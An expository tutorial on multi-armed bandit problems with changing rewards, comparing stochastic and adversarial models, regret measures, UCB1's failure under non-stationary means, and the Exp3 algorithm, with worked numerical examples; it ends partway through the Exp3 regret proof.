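# Multi-armed bandits with changing rewards: stochastic and adversarial models compared

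## Bandit problems, regret, and how rewards can change

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser can learn only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, does not know which pays best, and must choose one to play each turn. Mathematicians call the options arms, the turns rounds and the decision-maker the learner. Clinical trials, online advertising, pricing and the routing of data through a network all fit this pattern. In the textbook version each machine's odds stay the same, but in practice payoffs usually change, since demand shifts, network links become congested and people tire of an advertisement. Two bodies of theory deal with changing payoffs. In stochastic theory the payoffs are random draws whose averages may move. Adversarial theory includes no assumption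 about where the payoffs come from. The two use different algorithms and usually different measures of success, which makes their guarantees hard to compare.

A bandit problem has K arms and T rounds. In each round the learner pulls one arm, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and sees only that reward. This restriction is called bandit feedback. Each pull therefore provides both a reward and a little information about one arm. Pulling the arm with the best record so far (exploiting) earns well if the record is right. Pulling another arm (exploring) probably gives a lower reward now, but it is the only way to discover that the record was wrong.

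Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered a player who has two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for every head. If the player picks a coin at random and never switches, the average loss compared with always tossing the better coin can reach 50 cents per toss, which happens when one coin always lands heads and the other always tails. If the player instead keeps a coin after a head and switches after a tail, the long-run loss is at most 17.2 cents per toss. The worst case is then one coin that never lands heads paired with one that does so about 59% of the time. Robbins also showed how to drive the loss per toss to zero. The player tests each coin at set tosses that become increasingly rare, so that the share of tosses spent on testing approaches zero. On all other tosses, the player uses the coin with the better average so far. The proof relies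 on the law of large numbers, by which a coin's average over all past tosses converges to its true bias, provided that bias stays fixed.

### Origins

William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, posed the problem in 1933 for two rival medical treatments. In *On the Theory of Apportionment*, Thompson (1935) restated his proposal to give each treatment a share of the cases equal to the probability, on the evidence so far, that it is the better one. He tested the idea with a home-made randomiser, a cardboard box cover with ball bearings in it. In four runs of 40 simulated trials, with one treatment that always failed and one that failed half the time, the one that always failed got 5, 9, 7 and 5 of the trials. Robbins apparently did not know of this work, according to Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, and the term "two-armed bandit" first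 appeared in 1956. Jacko also includes the statistician Peter Whittle's recollection that the problem so drained Allied analysts during the war that somebody suggested dropping it over Germany as an instrument of "intellectual sabotage".

Later models let the arms change. Gittins and Jones (1974) let only the pulled arm change, and such arms are now called "rested". Whittle (1988) let every arm change whether or not anyone pulled it, and called this model a restless bandit. Niño-Mora (2026) reviews the large literature that followed in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019) point out in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards* that Whittle's planner knows the probability law governing how the arms change. The difficulty therefore lies in computing a good schedule.

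The adversarial model has separate origins in game theory. A 1968 paper by Baños studied players of an unknown repeated game who see only their own payoffs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe this problem as exactly equivalent to a bandit against an opponent who reacts. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire (1995) came to the model from computer science. In *Gambling in a rigged casino*, they proved that a randomising learner can keep its average reward close to that of the best single arm, however the rewards are chosen. They first bounded the total shortfall over $T$ rounds at order $T^{2/3}$, then improved this to roughly $\sqrt{T}$ by the 2002 journal version.

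### Two models of where rewards come from

In the stochastic model, the reward of arm $i$ in round $t$ is an independent random draw from a distribution with mean $\mu_{t,i}$. In the stationary case, the distribution is the same in every round, so the mean can be written $\mu_i$. In the non-stationary case, the distribution may change from round to round. The learner knows none of the means. The model assumes that each arm has a current mean, which the learner can estimate by taking enough noisy observations before the mean changes. Besbes and colleagues also assume that the path of the means does not depend on the learner's actions. Their model therefore excludes a price that attracts fewer buyers because the shop has used it too often.

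In the adversarial model, an adversary assigns every arm $i$ a reward $x_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 in each round $t$, and the rewards need not follow any distribution. The learner chooses an arm $I_t$ without knowing the assignment, then receives and sees $x_{t,I_t}$. "Adversary" here means whatever sets the rewards, which doesn't have to be hostile. The rewards may be drawn at random, so a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence also covers stochastic arms with drifting means.

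An oblivious adversary fixes the rewards of all K arms for all T rounds before play begins. An adaptive adversary may set each round's rewards based on the learner's past choices. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe that the distinction matters only when the learner randomises. If the learner follows a deterministic rule, an oblivious adversary can work out all its choices in advance. With two arms and 20,000 rounds, the adversary can assign a reward of 0 to the arm the learner will pull in each round and 1 to the other. The learner then earns nothing, while the table contains 20,000 ones, so always pulling the better arm would have given a total reward of at least 10,000. Every algorithm for the adversarial model therefore randomises its choices.

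### Regret, and the choice of comparison

Regret is the reward of some reference strategy minus the learner's reward. Nearly everything turns on which reference strategy one picks. Static regret uses the best single arm over the whole run:

$$R_{\text{static}} = \max_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{t,i} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{t,I_t}.$$

Switching regret uses the best sequence of arms $j_1,\dots,j_T$ that changes arm at most S times:

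$$R_{\text{switch}}(S) = \max_{(j_t)\text{ with at most }S\text{ switches}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{t,j_t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{t,I_t}.$$

Dynamic regret uses the best arm in every round. In the stochastic model the comparison runs on the means:

$$R_{\text{dynamic}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i \mu_{t,i} \;-\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{t,I_t}.$$

An example with K = 2 and T = 20,000 shows how much these can differ. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.9 in rounds 1 to 10,000 and 0.1 from then on. Arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.5 throughout. Always pulling arm 1 gives an expected total reward of 9,000 + 1,000 = 10,000, and always pulling arm 2 also gives 10,000. Pulling arm 1 in the first half and arm 2 in the second gives 9,000 + 5,000 = 14,000, the highest expected total of any sequence. Four ways of playing compare as follows, measured by mean rewards.

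| First half | Second half | Expected reward | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | Arm 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Arm 2 | Arm 2 | 10,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Arm 1 | Arm 2 | 14,000 | −4,000 | 0 |
| Arm 2 | Arm 1 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

A learner with zero static regret misses 4,000 of the reward it could have earned, which is more than a quarter of the total. It can get there without learning anything, since choosing an arm by a fair coin toss in every round earns 10,000 on average and so has an average static regret of zero. Static regret can also be negative, because a learner that switches at the right time beats every fixed arm. Switching regret with S = 0 is static regret, and with S = 1 it equals dynamic regret here, since the best sequence needs only one switch.

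Dynamic regret is defined using mean rewards so that it doesn't count bad luck as regret. Suppose two arms each independently pay 1 or 0 with equal probability. Any learner earns 0.5 per round on average, while a reference strategy that picks the better arm in every round after seeing the rewards would average 0.75. The difference is pure luck, and comparing means removes it. Static regret has a milder form of the same problem, because over 20,000 rounds the luckier of the two arms will finish, on average, about 40 above its expected total. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi therefore distinguish expected regret, where the reference is the arm that turned out best on the realised rewards, from pseudo-regret, where it is the arm that is best in expectation. Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret, and most results for stochastic bandits concern pseudo-regret.

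In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) allowed any sequence of pulls as the reference in the adversarial problem, and noted that no learner can do well against all of them. With two arms, for example, the adversary can toss a coin beforehand for each round to decide which arm pays 1 and which pays 0. Over 20,000 rounds, any learner then earns 10,000 on average, while the best sequence earns 20,000. Auer and colleagues therefore let the regret bound grow with what they call the hardness of the reference sequence, which is roughly the number of times it switches arms.

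In *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit*, Chen, Yang and Zhang (2022) vary the switch limit to move from static to dynamic regret. (They count segments, so their budget is one more than S.) In their example with three arms and three rounds, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 only in round 1, arm 2 only in round 2 and arm 3 only in round 3. The reference strategy earns 1 with no switches, 2 with one switch and 3 with two, although the environment is the same in all three cases. They suggest that the limit reflects how ambitious the learner is. For example, a firm entering a new market might compare its prices with the best single price of the month or with the best price of each day.

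Adversarial algorithms achieve regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ even when rewards can change arbitrarily, while the best possible regret for gently drifting stochastic arms is larger, of order $T^{2/3}$. Chen and colleagues explain that the adversarial rate is smaller because it is measured against one fixed arm, a weaker reference than the best arm in every round. Against that stronger reference, an unrestricted adversary forces regret proportional to $T$.

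Static regret is harder to interpret when the adversary is adaptive. Its formula adds up arm $i$'s rewards in the rounds as they were actually played, but the adversary might have set different rewards if the learner had pulled arm $i$ every time. In their 1995 paper, Auer and colleagues called the definition "a bit strange" in this case, though they found a use for it in repeated games. Policy regret is meant to fix this by comparing the learner with what a fixed arm would have earned had the learner played it from the start.

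### Measuring how much the rewards change

Since the worst case is hopeless for dynamic regret, any useful bound has to depend on how much the environment moves. The simplest measure is L, the number of rounds at which the mean rewards change. The other common one is the variation budget V, which Besbes and colleagues put at the centre of their analysis. It is an upper bound on the total movement of the means, where each round contributes the largest change in any arm:

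$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_i\,\bigl|\mu_{t+1,i}-\mu_{t,i}\bigr| \;\le\; V.$$

In the running example arm 1 drops once, by 0.8, and arm 2 never moves, so L = 1 and V = 0.8. If arm 1 instead falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in equal steps over the whole run, each of the 19,999 steps is about 0.00004. V is still 0.8, but L rises from 1 to 19,999, its maximum. Each fixed arm still earns 10,000. S = 1 is still enough for the best sequence, which switches around the middle and now earns about 12,000.

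L and V describe the environment and S describes the sequence the learner is compared with, but the three are related. The best arm can only change when some mean changes, so the best sequence needs at most L switches, and dynamic regret is the same as switching regret with S = L. Since no mean can move by more than 1 at a time, the total movement V is at most L. Both L and V are imperfect measures of difficulty because they count movement that doesn't affect which arm is best. For example, adding a third arm to the running example that alternates between 0.1 and 0.3 from round to round leaves the best sequence unchanged but raises the total movement from 0.8 to about 4,000. The movement can also happen at any time. Besbes and colleagues give two pairs of oscillating arms that both have V = 3, but one pair oscillates throughout the horizon and the other only in the first and last thirds.

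These measures are still standard in the field. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, states minimax dynamic regret in terms of a variation budget and a second budget for the noise in the rewards. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) counts changes in mean reward separately for each class of arms, and lists global change counts, variation budgets and the switches of the comparison sequence among the quantities in earlier work. It also distinguishes all of these from a corruption budget, which limits the total amount by which an adversary may alter the rewards of an otherwise fixed stochastic bandit.

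### What the growth orders mean

Theorems about bandits usually give the order at which regret grows with T. The central quantity is minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee over a class of environments. Four orders come up again and again. With all constants set to 1, they come to this:

| Order | T = 20,000 | T = 2,000,000 | Loss per round at T = 2,000,000 |
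|---|---|---|---|
| $\log T$ | 10 | 15 | 0.000007 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 141 | 1,414 | 0.0007 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 737 | 15,874 | 0.008 |
| $T$ | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 1 |

When regret grows more slowly than T, regret per round goes to zero, and the learner does as well as its reference strategy in the long run. If regret grows linearly, the learner keeps falling short by a fixed average amount per round. In the running example, sticking to one arm gives a dynamic regret of 0.2 per round, and this figure stays the same in a longer run if the change still comes at the midpoint.

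Logarithmic regret is possible in stationary stochastic bandits when the gap Δ between the best arm's mean and another arm's is fixed. Regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ when the gap can be the worst one for the given T. Telling apart two arms whose means differ by Δ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ pulls. For T = 20,000, the worst gap is about 0.007, because $1/\Delta^2$ is then about 20,000. A learner who never finds the better arm may lose 0.007 on each round, or about 141 in total, which is $\sqrt{T}$. Smaller gaps cause less regret because each wrong pull loses less, and larger ones because the learner detects them sooner. The two results are consistent because, as Auer and colleagues explained in 2002, the logarithmic result holds the arms fixed as T grows, whereas the square-root result allows the arms to depend on T. In the second case, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable even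 when rewards are drawn at random.

Minimax dynamic regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ when V stays constant as T grows. Besbes and colleagues show that regret must be linear in T if V grows in proportion to T. In the running example, $T^{2/3}$ is about 737, and a learner with that much dynamic regret would earn about 13,260 of the available 14,000, compared with 10,000 for either fixed arm.

Order notation omits constants that can matter at realistic values of T. At T = 20,000, a regret bound of $100\log T$ is about 990 and one of $5\sqrt{T}$ is about 707. The logarithmic bound grows more slowly but remains the worse of the two until T reaches roughly 50,000.

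## Upper confidence bound algorithms and why changing rewards defeat them

Robbins's rule fixed in advance the rounds on which the learner tests the arm that looks worse. Lai and Robbins (1985) replaced this schedule with an index, a number computed from each arm's record of pulls and rewards, and had the learner pull the arm with the highest index. Their index was hard to compute, but Agrawal (1995) found one that needs little more than an arm's total reward and number of pulls. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, simplified it further into UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") and proved a guarantee for every run length, whereas earlier results held only in the limit of very long runs.

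### The index

UCB1 pulls every arm once. From then on, in round $t$, it pulls the arm with the largest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average reward from arm $i$ so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has pulled it. The square root is a bonus for being poorly known.

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ rewards between 0 and 1 all have mean $\mu$, their average exceeds $\mu$ by $a$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2na^2}$, and the same limit applies to falling below $\mu$ by $a$ or more. Setting $a$ equal to the bonus makes this limit $e^{-4\ln t} = t^{-4}$, which at round 100 is one in a hundred million. So the index is almost always above the arm's true mean. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner considers every environment that fits the data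 and acts as though the most favourable one were true. If the optimism is justified, the learner earns well, and if not, the pull adds to the arm's record and its index tends to fall.

The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pulls, so four times as many pulls halve it. At round 10,000, an arm with 94 pulls has a bonus of 0.44 and one with 9,906 pulls has a bonus of 0.04. While an arm goes unpulled, its bonus grows with $\ln t$, so UCB1 never abandons it, but the logarithm grows so slowly that UCB1 pulls the arm at longer and longer intervals.

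### How many times UCB1 pulls a worse arm

With fixed means, regret is the sum over the worse arms of the gap times the expected number of pulls, so it is enough to count pulls. Suppose UCB1 pulls arm $i$, whose mean is Δ below the best. Then at least one of three things must be true:

- The best arm has been unlucky: its average is below its mean by at least its bonus.
- Arm $i$ has been lucky: its average is above its mean by at least its bonus.
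- Arm $i$ has had too few pulls: twice its bonus is more than Δ.

If all three were false, the best arm's index would be above $\mu^*$ (the best mean), while arm $i$'s index would be below $\mu_i$ plus twice its bonus, and so no higher than $\mu^*$. UCB1 would then have pulled the best arm.

Arm $i$ stops having too few pulls once $2\sqrt{2\ln T/n_i} \le \Delta$, which rearranges to $n_i \ge 8\ln T/\Delta^2$. Bad or good luck can cause further pulls, but Hoeffding's inequality makes each such event so improbable that they add fewer than five pulls on average over the whole run, however long it is. The expected number of pulls of arm $i$ is therefore at most

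$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3},$$

and multiplying by the gap gives regret of about $8\ln T/\Delta$ per worse arm.

In the first half of the running example (means 0.9 and 0.5, so Δ = 0.4, over 10,000 rounds), the bound allows 465 pulls of arm 2, but the actual number is about 94. The bound is loose because the proof must cover averages a full bonus away from their means, and typical averages are much closer.

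### What no algorithm can beat

Logarithmic regret is the best possible on stationary problems. Lai and Robbins proved this for every policy that is good across the board, meaning that on any fixed set of arms its pulls of a worse arm grow more slowly than every power of $T$. For arms that pay 0 or 1, such a policy must in the long run pull worse arm $i$ at least about

$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}$$

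times. Here kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence one pull provides, on average, for telling an arm with mean $\mu_i$ from one with mean $\mu^*$.

The proof compares the real problem with an altered one in which arm $i$ is slightly better than the original best arm. A learner that pulls arm $i$ too few times cannot tell which problem it faces. It would therefore also pull arm $i$ too rarely in the altered problem and incur large regret there, which contradicts the assumption that the policy performs well on every problem.

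For means of 0.5 and 0.9 the divergence is 0.51, so the formula gives about 18 pulls in 10,000 rounds, compared with 94 for UCB1. The formula describes the limit as the number of rounds grows, so 18 is only a guide for 10,000 rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a variant, KL-UCB, that removes the difference for arms whose rewards are 0 or 1 by using the divergence in its index. They also report that Thompson's 1933 rule achieves essentially the same logarithmic regret as UCB.

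The bound $8\ln T/\Delta$ is useless for tiny gaps because it goes to infinity as $\Delta$ approaches zero. But a learner loses at most $\Delta T$ by pulling an arm that is worse by $\Delta$. With two arms and T = 20,000, both bounds are about 1,260 at a gap of about 0.063, so UCB1's regret is at most about 1,260 for any gap. With K arms, the same reasoning gives a gap-free bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, while the minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both kinds of bound for UCB and notes that the gap-dependent one is often tighter.

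A tighter proof could not remove the extra logarithm from the regret bound for standard UCB. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) shows that the algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ when the gap is of order $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$. Audibert and Bubeck's modified index, MOSS, removes the logarithm.

### Where the proof needs a fixed mean

UCB1's guarantee does not hold when an arm's mean reward changes, because its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality limits the distance between an arm's average reward and the mean of the rewards in that average, which requires all those rewards to have the same mean. Auer and colleagues point out that an arm's rewards need not be independent of each other, or of the other arms' rewards, as long as each reward's expected value, given the arm's earlier rewards, is always $\mu_i$.

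At round 10,001 of the running example, arm 1's mean has just become 0.1, but its average is still 0.9. The average is 0.8 too high, and the bonus is only 0.04. Under the inequality, an error that large has a probability of less than $t^{-4}$, or one in $10^{16}$, but the change in the mean makes it certain. The error then stays larger than the bonus for the rest of the run. Arm 1 is now the worse arm, and the argument that limits how often the algorithm pulls a worse arm no longer applies to it.

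### UCB1 on the running example

We can estimate the resulting regret by replacing every random average with its expected value. UCB1 always pulls the arm with the higher index, which keeps the two indices roughly equal, so we can estimate how many times each arm has been pulled by any round by setting the indices equal. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) supports this kind of approximation for stationary arms, where the ratio of UCB1's regret to the regret computed from non-random pull counts is approximately 1. After a change in rewards, the calculated figures are approximate, and single runs will vary around them.

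| Round | Arm 1: pulls | Arm 1: average + bonus | Arm 2: pulls | Arm 2: average + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,906 | 0.900 + 0.043 = 0.943 | 94 | 0.500 + 0.443 = 0.943 |
| 12,000 | 11,806 | 0.771 + 0.040 = 0.811 | 194 | 0.500 + 0.311 = 0.811 |
| 15,000 | 14,440 | 0.649 + 0.036 = 0.685 | 560 | 0.500 + 0.185 = 0.685 |
| 20,000 | 17,443 | 0.554 + 0.034 = 0.588 | 2,557 | 0.500 + 0.088 = 0.588 |

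Between rounds 10,000 and 20,000, UCB1 pulls arm 1 another 7,537 times, though its reward is 0.1 and arm 2's is 0.5. This loses 7,537 × 0.4, or about 3,015. The 94 pulls of arm 2 in the first half lost 0.4 each, bringing the dynamic regret to about 3,050, compared with a maximum possible reward of 14,000.

Arm 1's average never falls below arm 2's during the run. To bring it down to 0.5, the learner would need about as many rewards at 0.1 as it had collected at 0.9, which takes 9,906 pulls. A learner that followed the better average would have stayed on arm 1 nearly to the end. UCB1 leaves arm 1 sooner only because of arm 2's bonus, which shrinks each time UCB1 pulls arm 2.

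UCB1 still does better than any single arm. It earns about 10,950, against 10,000 for either fixed arm, so its static regret is about −950. By the usual standard of the stationary theory it has done well. What it has failed to do is track the change. (An adversary can inflict large static regret on UCB1 too, as on any deterministic policy, but that takes a different sequence of rewards.)

UCB1 does worse on a longer run. With T = 2,000,000 and the change again at the midpoint, the same calculation gives about 924,000 plays of arm 1 in the last million rounds. The share of post-change rounds spent on the wrong arm rises from 75% to 92%, because the old record is a hundred times longer and the exploration bonus is a smaller part of the index.

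Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, saw the same problem in a simulation with three arms and 10,000 rounds. Two arms had fixed means of 0.5 and 0.3. The third had a mean of 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it was 0.9. UCB1 found the improved arm quickly because it had rarely pulled that arm, so the arm's confidence interval was still wide. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to return to the arm with mean 0.5. In a second simulation, where one arm's mean rose and fell smoothly around the other's, UCB1 failed to identify which arm was better at a given time.

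UCB1 is therefore slow to leave a favoured arm whose mean reward has dropped. This weakness looks fixable, because the learner is still pulling the arm and sees the low rewards. If the mean were still 0.9, the probability of 50 pulls averaging 0.1 would be less than $e^{-64}$. UCB1 responds slowly because it averages these 50 rewards with 10,000 old ones. The natural remedy is to average only recent rewards, as Garivier and Moulines go on to do.

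### An abandoned arm that improves

The problem is harder to fix when the arm that changes is one the learner rarely pulls. Suppose arm 1 has a mean of 0.5 throughout and arm 2 starts at 0.1. The gap is again 0.4, so UCB1 again pulls arm 2 about 94 times in the first 10,000 rounds, and then only about 12 times in the next 10,000, or roughly once every 800 rounds. If arm 2 rises to 0.9 just after one of these pulls and drops back before the next, the learner loses 0.4 in every round of the rise. Averaging the rewards differently would not help, because the learner has no observations of arm 2 from that period.

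If the rise lasts, UCB1 may detect it soon after it next pulls the arm, as in the simulation above. But the wait for that pull grows with the length of the run. Around round 1,500,000, UCB1 pulls such an arm roughly once in 100,000 rounds.

One might hope that a cleverer policy could keep logarithmic regret on stationary problems and still notice such rises in time. Theorem 31.2 in *Bandit Algorithms* (2020), the textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári, rules this out. Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021) give the full proof in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*. The theorem concerns two arms whose rewards are their means plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so rewards are not confined to [0,1] here. Take any policy, and any stationary problem with a gap Δ between 0 and 1. Let $R$ be the policy's regret on it, and suppose that $R$ grows more slowly than $T$. Then for all sufficiently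 large $T$ there is a second problem, whose means change at most twice and whose gap is at least Δ in every round, on which the policy's dynamic regret is at least

$$\frac{T}{22\,R}.$$

The smaller the regret on the stationary problem, the larger the guaranteed regret on the changing one.

The proof hides an improvement where the policy looks least, much as Lai and Robbins altered an arm that the learner pulls too seldom.

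1. Call the worse arm of the stationary problem arm 2. The policy's regret is Δ times its expected number of pulls of arm 2, so that number is $N = R/\Delta$.
2. Cut the run into $M = 2\Delta^2 N = 2\Delta R$ blocks of equal length (ignoring rounding). In at least one block the policy makes, on average, no more than $N/M = 1/(2\Delta^2)$ pulls of arm 2.
3. Raise arm 2's mean by 2Δ inside that block and leave everything else alone. Arm 2 is now better by Δ within the block and worse by Δ outside it. The means change twice, once at each end.
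4. Measure how well the policy's data can tell the two problems apart. A pull of arm 2 inside the block contributes a divergence of $(2\Delta)^2/2 = 2\Delta^2$, and pulls elsewhere contribute nothing. With $1/(2\Delta^2)$ pulls the total is at most 1.
5. A standard inequality turns this into probabilities. Take the chance that the policy pulls arm 2 in at least half of the block in the stationary problem, and the chance that it does so in less than half of the block in the altered one. These must add up to at least $1/(2e)$, about 0.18.
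6. When the blocks are long, the chance in the stationary problem is negligible, since the policy averages only $1/(2\Delta^2)$ pulls there. So in the altered problem, with a probability of about 0.18, the policy spends at least half of the block on the wrong arm.
7. Half a block is $T/(2M)$ rounds, and each wrong pull costs Δ. The regret is at least $\Delta \cdot \frac{T}{2M} \cdot \frac{1}{2e} = \frac{T}{8eR}$, and $8e$ is 21.7, which the theorem rounds up to 22.

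### The price of logarithmic regret

By the theorem, any policy with logarithmic regret on stationary problems has regret of order $T/\ln T$, which is nearly linear, on some problem with two changes. The result applies to the whole UCB1 family and to Thompson sampling. No tuning or change of index can avoid this near-linear regret without giving up logarithmic regret on stationary problems.

$T/(22R)$ is small in short runs. For a policy whose stationary regret matches UCB1's for a gap of 0.4, that regret is about 42 at T = 20,000, and $T/(22R)$ is only about 22. At T = 2,000,000 the figures are 71 and about 1,280, and at T = 200,000,000 they are 96 and about 95,000. The formula explains little about the running example, where UCB1 lost 3,050 because it was slow to leave a bad arm. It matters because it holds for every policy and grows almost as fast as $T$.

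A policy can guard against changing rewards by exploring more. By the theorem, the product of its regret on stationary problems and its regret on changing ones is at least $T/22$. A policy that accepts regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on stationary problems therefore faces a lower bound of only order $\sqrt{T}$ on changing ones, but no policy can keep both below $\sqrt{T/22}$. The ε-greedy rule, which is old and simple, is a crude example of this trade-off. It pulls a random arm with a fixed probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average. Auer and colleagues observe that its regret grows linearly because the random pulls never stop, and call it "the obvious fix" to let ε go to zero at a rate of $1/t$, which makes the regret logarithmic. That is right when the means are fixed, but when they change, the random pulls it removes are the ones that would have found an improved arm.

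*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) derives a related dilemma even when the learner knows the possible means in advance, so its only possible mistake is reacting at the wrong time. A policy that is too unstable often behaves as if a change had occurred and loses reward when none has, while one that is too stable reacts late to a real change.

Garivier and Moulines proved an earlier version of the theorem for bounded rewards, which suggests that the bad case can arise without an opponent who knows the policy. They place the improved period at random, with every block equally likely, and the expected regret is still at least a constant times $T/R$, as long as the policy pulls the worse arm neither too few nor too many times. Their constant depends on the reward distributions, whereas Lattimore and Szepesvári's constant of 22 does not.

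In stationary problems, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable only if the gap between the arms' mean rewards shrinks as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Garivier and Moulines point out that once the means can change twice, it is unavoidable even when the gap is fixed and as large as that between means of 0.5 and 0.1.

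## Exponential weights: guarantees without assumptions about rewards

UCB1's guarantee no longer holds after an arm's mean reward changes, because its proof assumes that this mean is constant. A guarantee for arbitrary rewards cannot rely on means. UCB1 cannot have such a guarantee, however quickly it reacts to changes, because it is deterministic and therefore predictable.

Suppose UCB1 plays two arms for 20,000 rounds and breaks ties in favour of arm 1. Before play begins, the adversary fixes the rewards so that arm 2 gives 1 in odd rounds, arm 1 gives 1 in even rounds, and all other rewards are 0. UCB1 pulls arm 1 in round 1 and arm 2 in round 2, and gets 0 both times. The two arms now have equal averages and equal bonuses, so UCB1 returns to arm 1 and gets 0 again. It alternates like this for the whole run and receives a total reward of 0, whereas pulling either arm in every round would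 have given 10,000.

The same trick works against every deterministic policy, with any number of arms. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use an adversary that gives a reward of 1 to a single arm in each round, always arm 1 or arm 2, which forces a static regret of at least $T/2$. A stronger adversary gives a reward of 1 to every arm except the one the policy is about to pull. The policy then earns nothing, while the best arm earns at least $(1-1/K)T$, which is 90% of the maximum with ten arms.

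A learner that chooses its arm by tossing a fair coin in each round earns 10,000 on average from the reward table on which UCB1 earned nothing. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm, and even its current probabilities, but must set the rewards before the learner draws an arm. Coin tossing ignores the rewards observed so far, so the learner needs a random rule that shifts probability towards arms with higher rewards, even though it sees only one arm's reward per round.

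### Exp3

The standard rule of this kind is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Auer and colleagues adapted it from Hedge, Freund and Schapire's algorithm for learners who see every arm's reward. Exp3 keeps a weight $w_i$ for each arm, starting at 1, and has one parameter γ between 0 and 1. In each round $t$ it does the following, where $W_t$ is the sum of the weights.

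1. Give arm $i$ the probability $p_{t,i} = (1-\gamma)\,\dfrac{w_i}{W_t} + \dfrac{\gamma}{K}$.
2. Draw an arm $I_t$ with these probabilities and receive its reward $x_{t,I_t}$.
3. Estimate every arm's reward: $\hat{x}_{t,i} = x_{t,i}/p_{t,i}$ for the arm drawn, and 0 for all the others.
4. Multiply each weight $w_i$ by $\exp(\gamma\,\hat{x}_{t,i}/K)$.

The mixing parameter γ spreads a small share of the probability evenly across the arms, so each arm is chosen with probability at least $\gamma/K$. Without that share, the algorithm could almost stop choosing an arm whose first rewards were poor and miss its good rewards later.

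Step 3 looks odd at first, since it records a 0 for arms that may well have paid something. The division makes up for this. The learner sees arm $i$'s reward with probability $p_{t,i}$ and then records $x_{t,i}/p_{t,i}$. Otherwise it records 0. On average it records

$$p_{t,i}\cdot\frac{x_{t,i}}{p_{t,i}} + (1-p_{t,i})\cdot 0 = x_{t,i},$$

which is the true reward. The estimate is unbiased for every arm, including the ones the learner did not pull. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

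Here are three rounds with K = 2 and γ = 0.2, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice but makes the changes easy to see. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.9 and arm 2 a reward of 0.5, as in the first half of the running example but without the noise. Suppose the algorithm draws arm 1, then arm 2, then arm 1.

| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Draw and reward | Estimate for the arm drawn |
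|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | arm 1 pays 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.500 = 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.197, 1 | 0.536, 0.464 | arm 2 pays 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.464 = 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.197, 1.114 | 0.514, 0.486 | arm 1 pays 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.514 = 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.426, 1.114 | 0.549, 0.451 | | |

After round 1, arm 1's weight becomes $e^{0.1\times 1.80} = 1.197$. Its share of the total weight is then 0.545, and its new probability is 0.8 × 0.545 + 0.1 = 0.536. In round 2, the worse arm's share rises only because the learner drew it. Rewards are never negative, so in this version of Exp3 a pull cannot lower an arm's weight. Over many rounds, arm 1's weight outgrows arm 2's because its exponent grows by 0.09 per round on average and arm 2's by 0.05, whatever the probabilities are at the time. A rarely drawn arm's weight increases less often but by larger amounts. If arm 1's probability had fallen to 0.1, one reward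 of 0.9 would count as 9.

### Why the regret is at most of order √(TK ln K)

The proof tracks the total weight $W_t$, which cannot grow much if the learner earns little but must grow a lot if some arm has a large estimated total reward. Let $G$ be the learner's total reward, $G_j$ arm $j$'s true total reward, $\hat{G}_j$ the estimate of $G_j$, and $G_{\max}$ the largest $G_j$.

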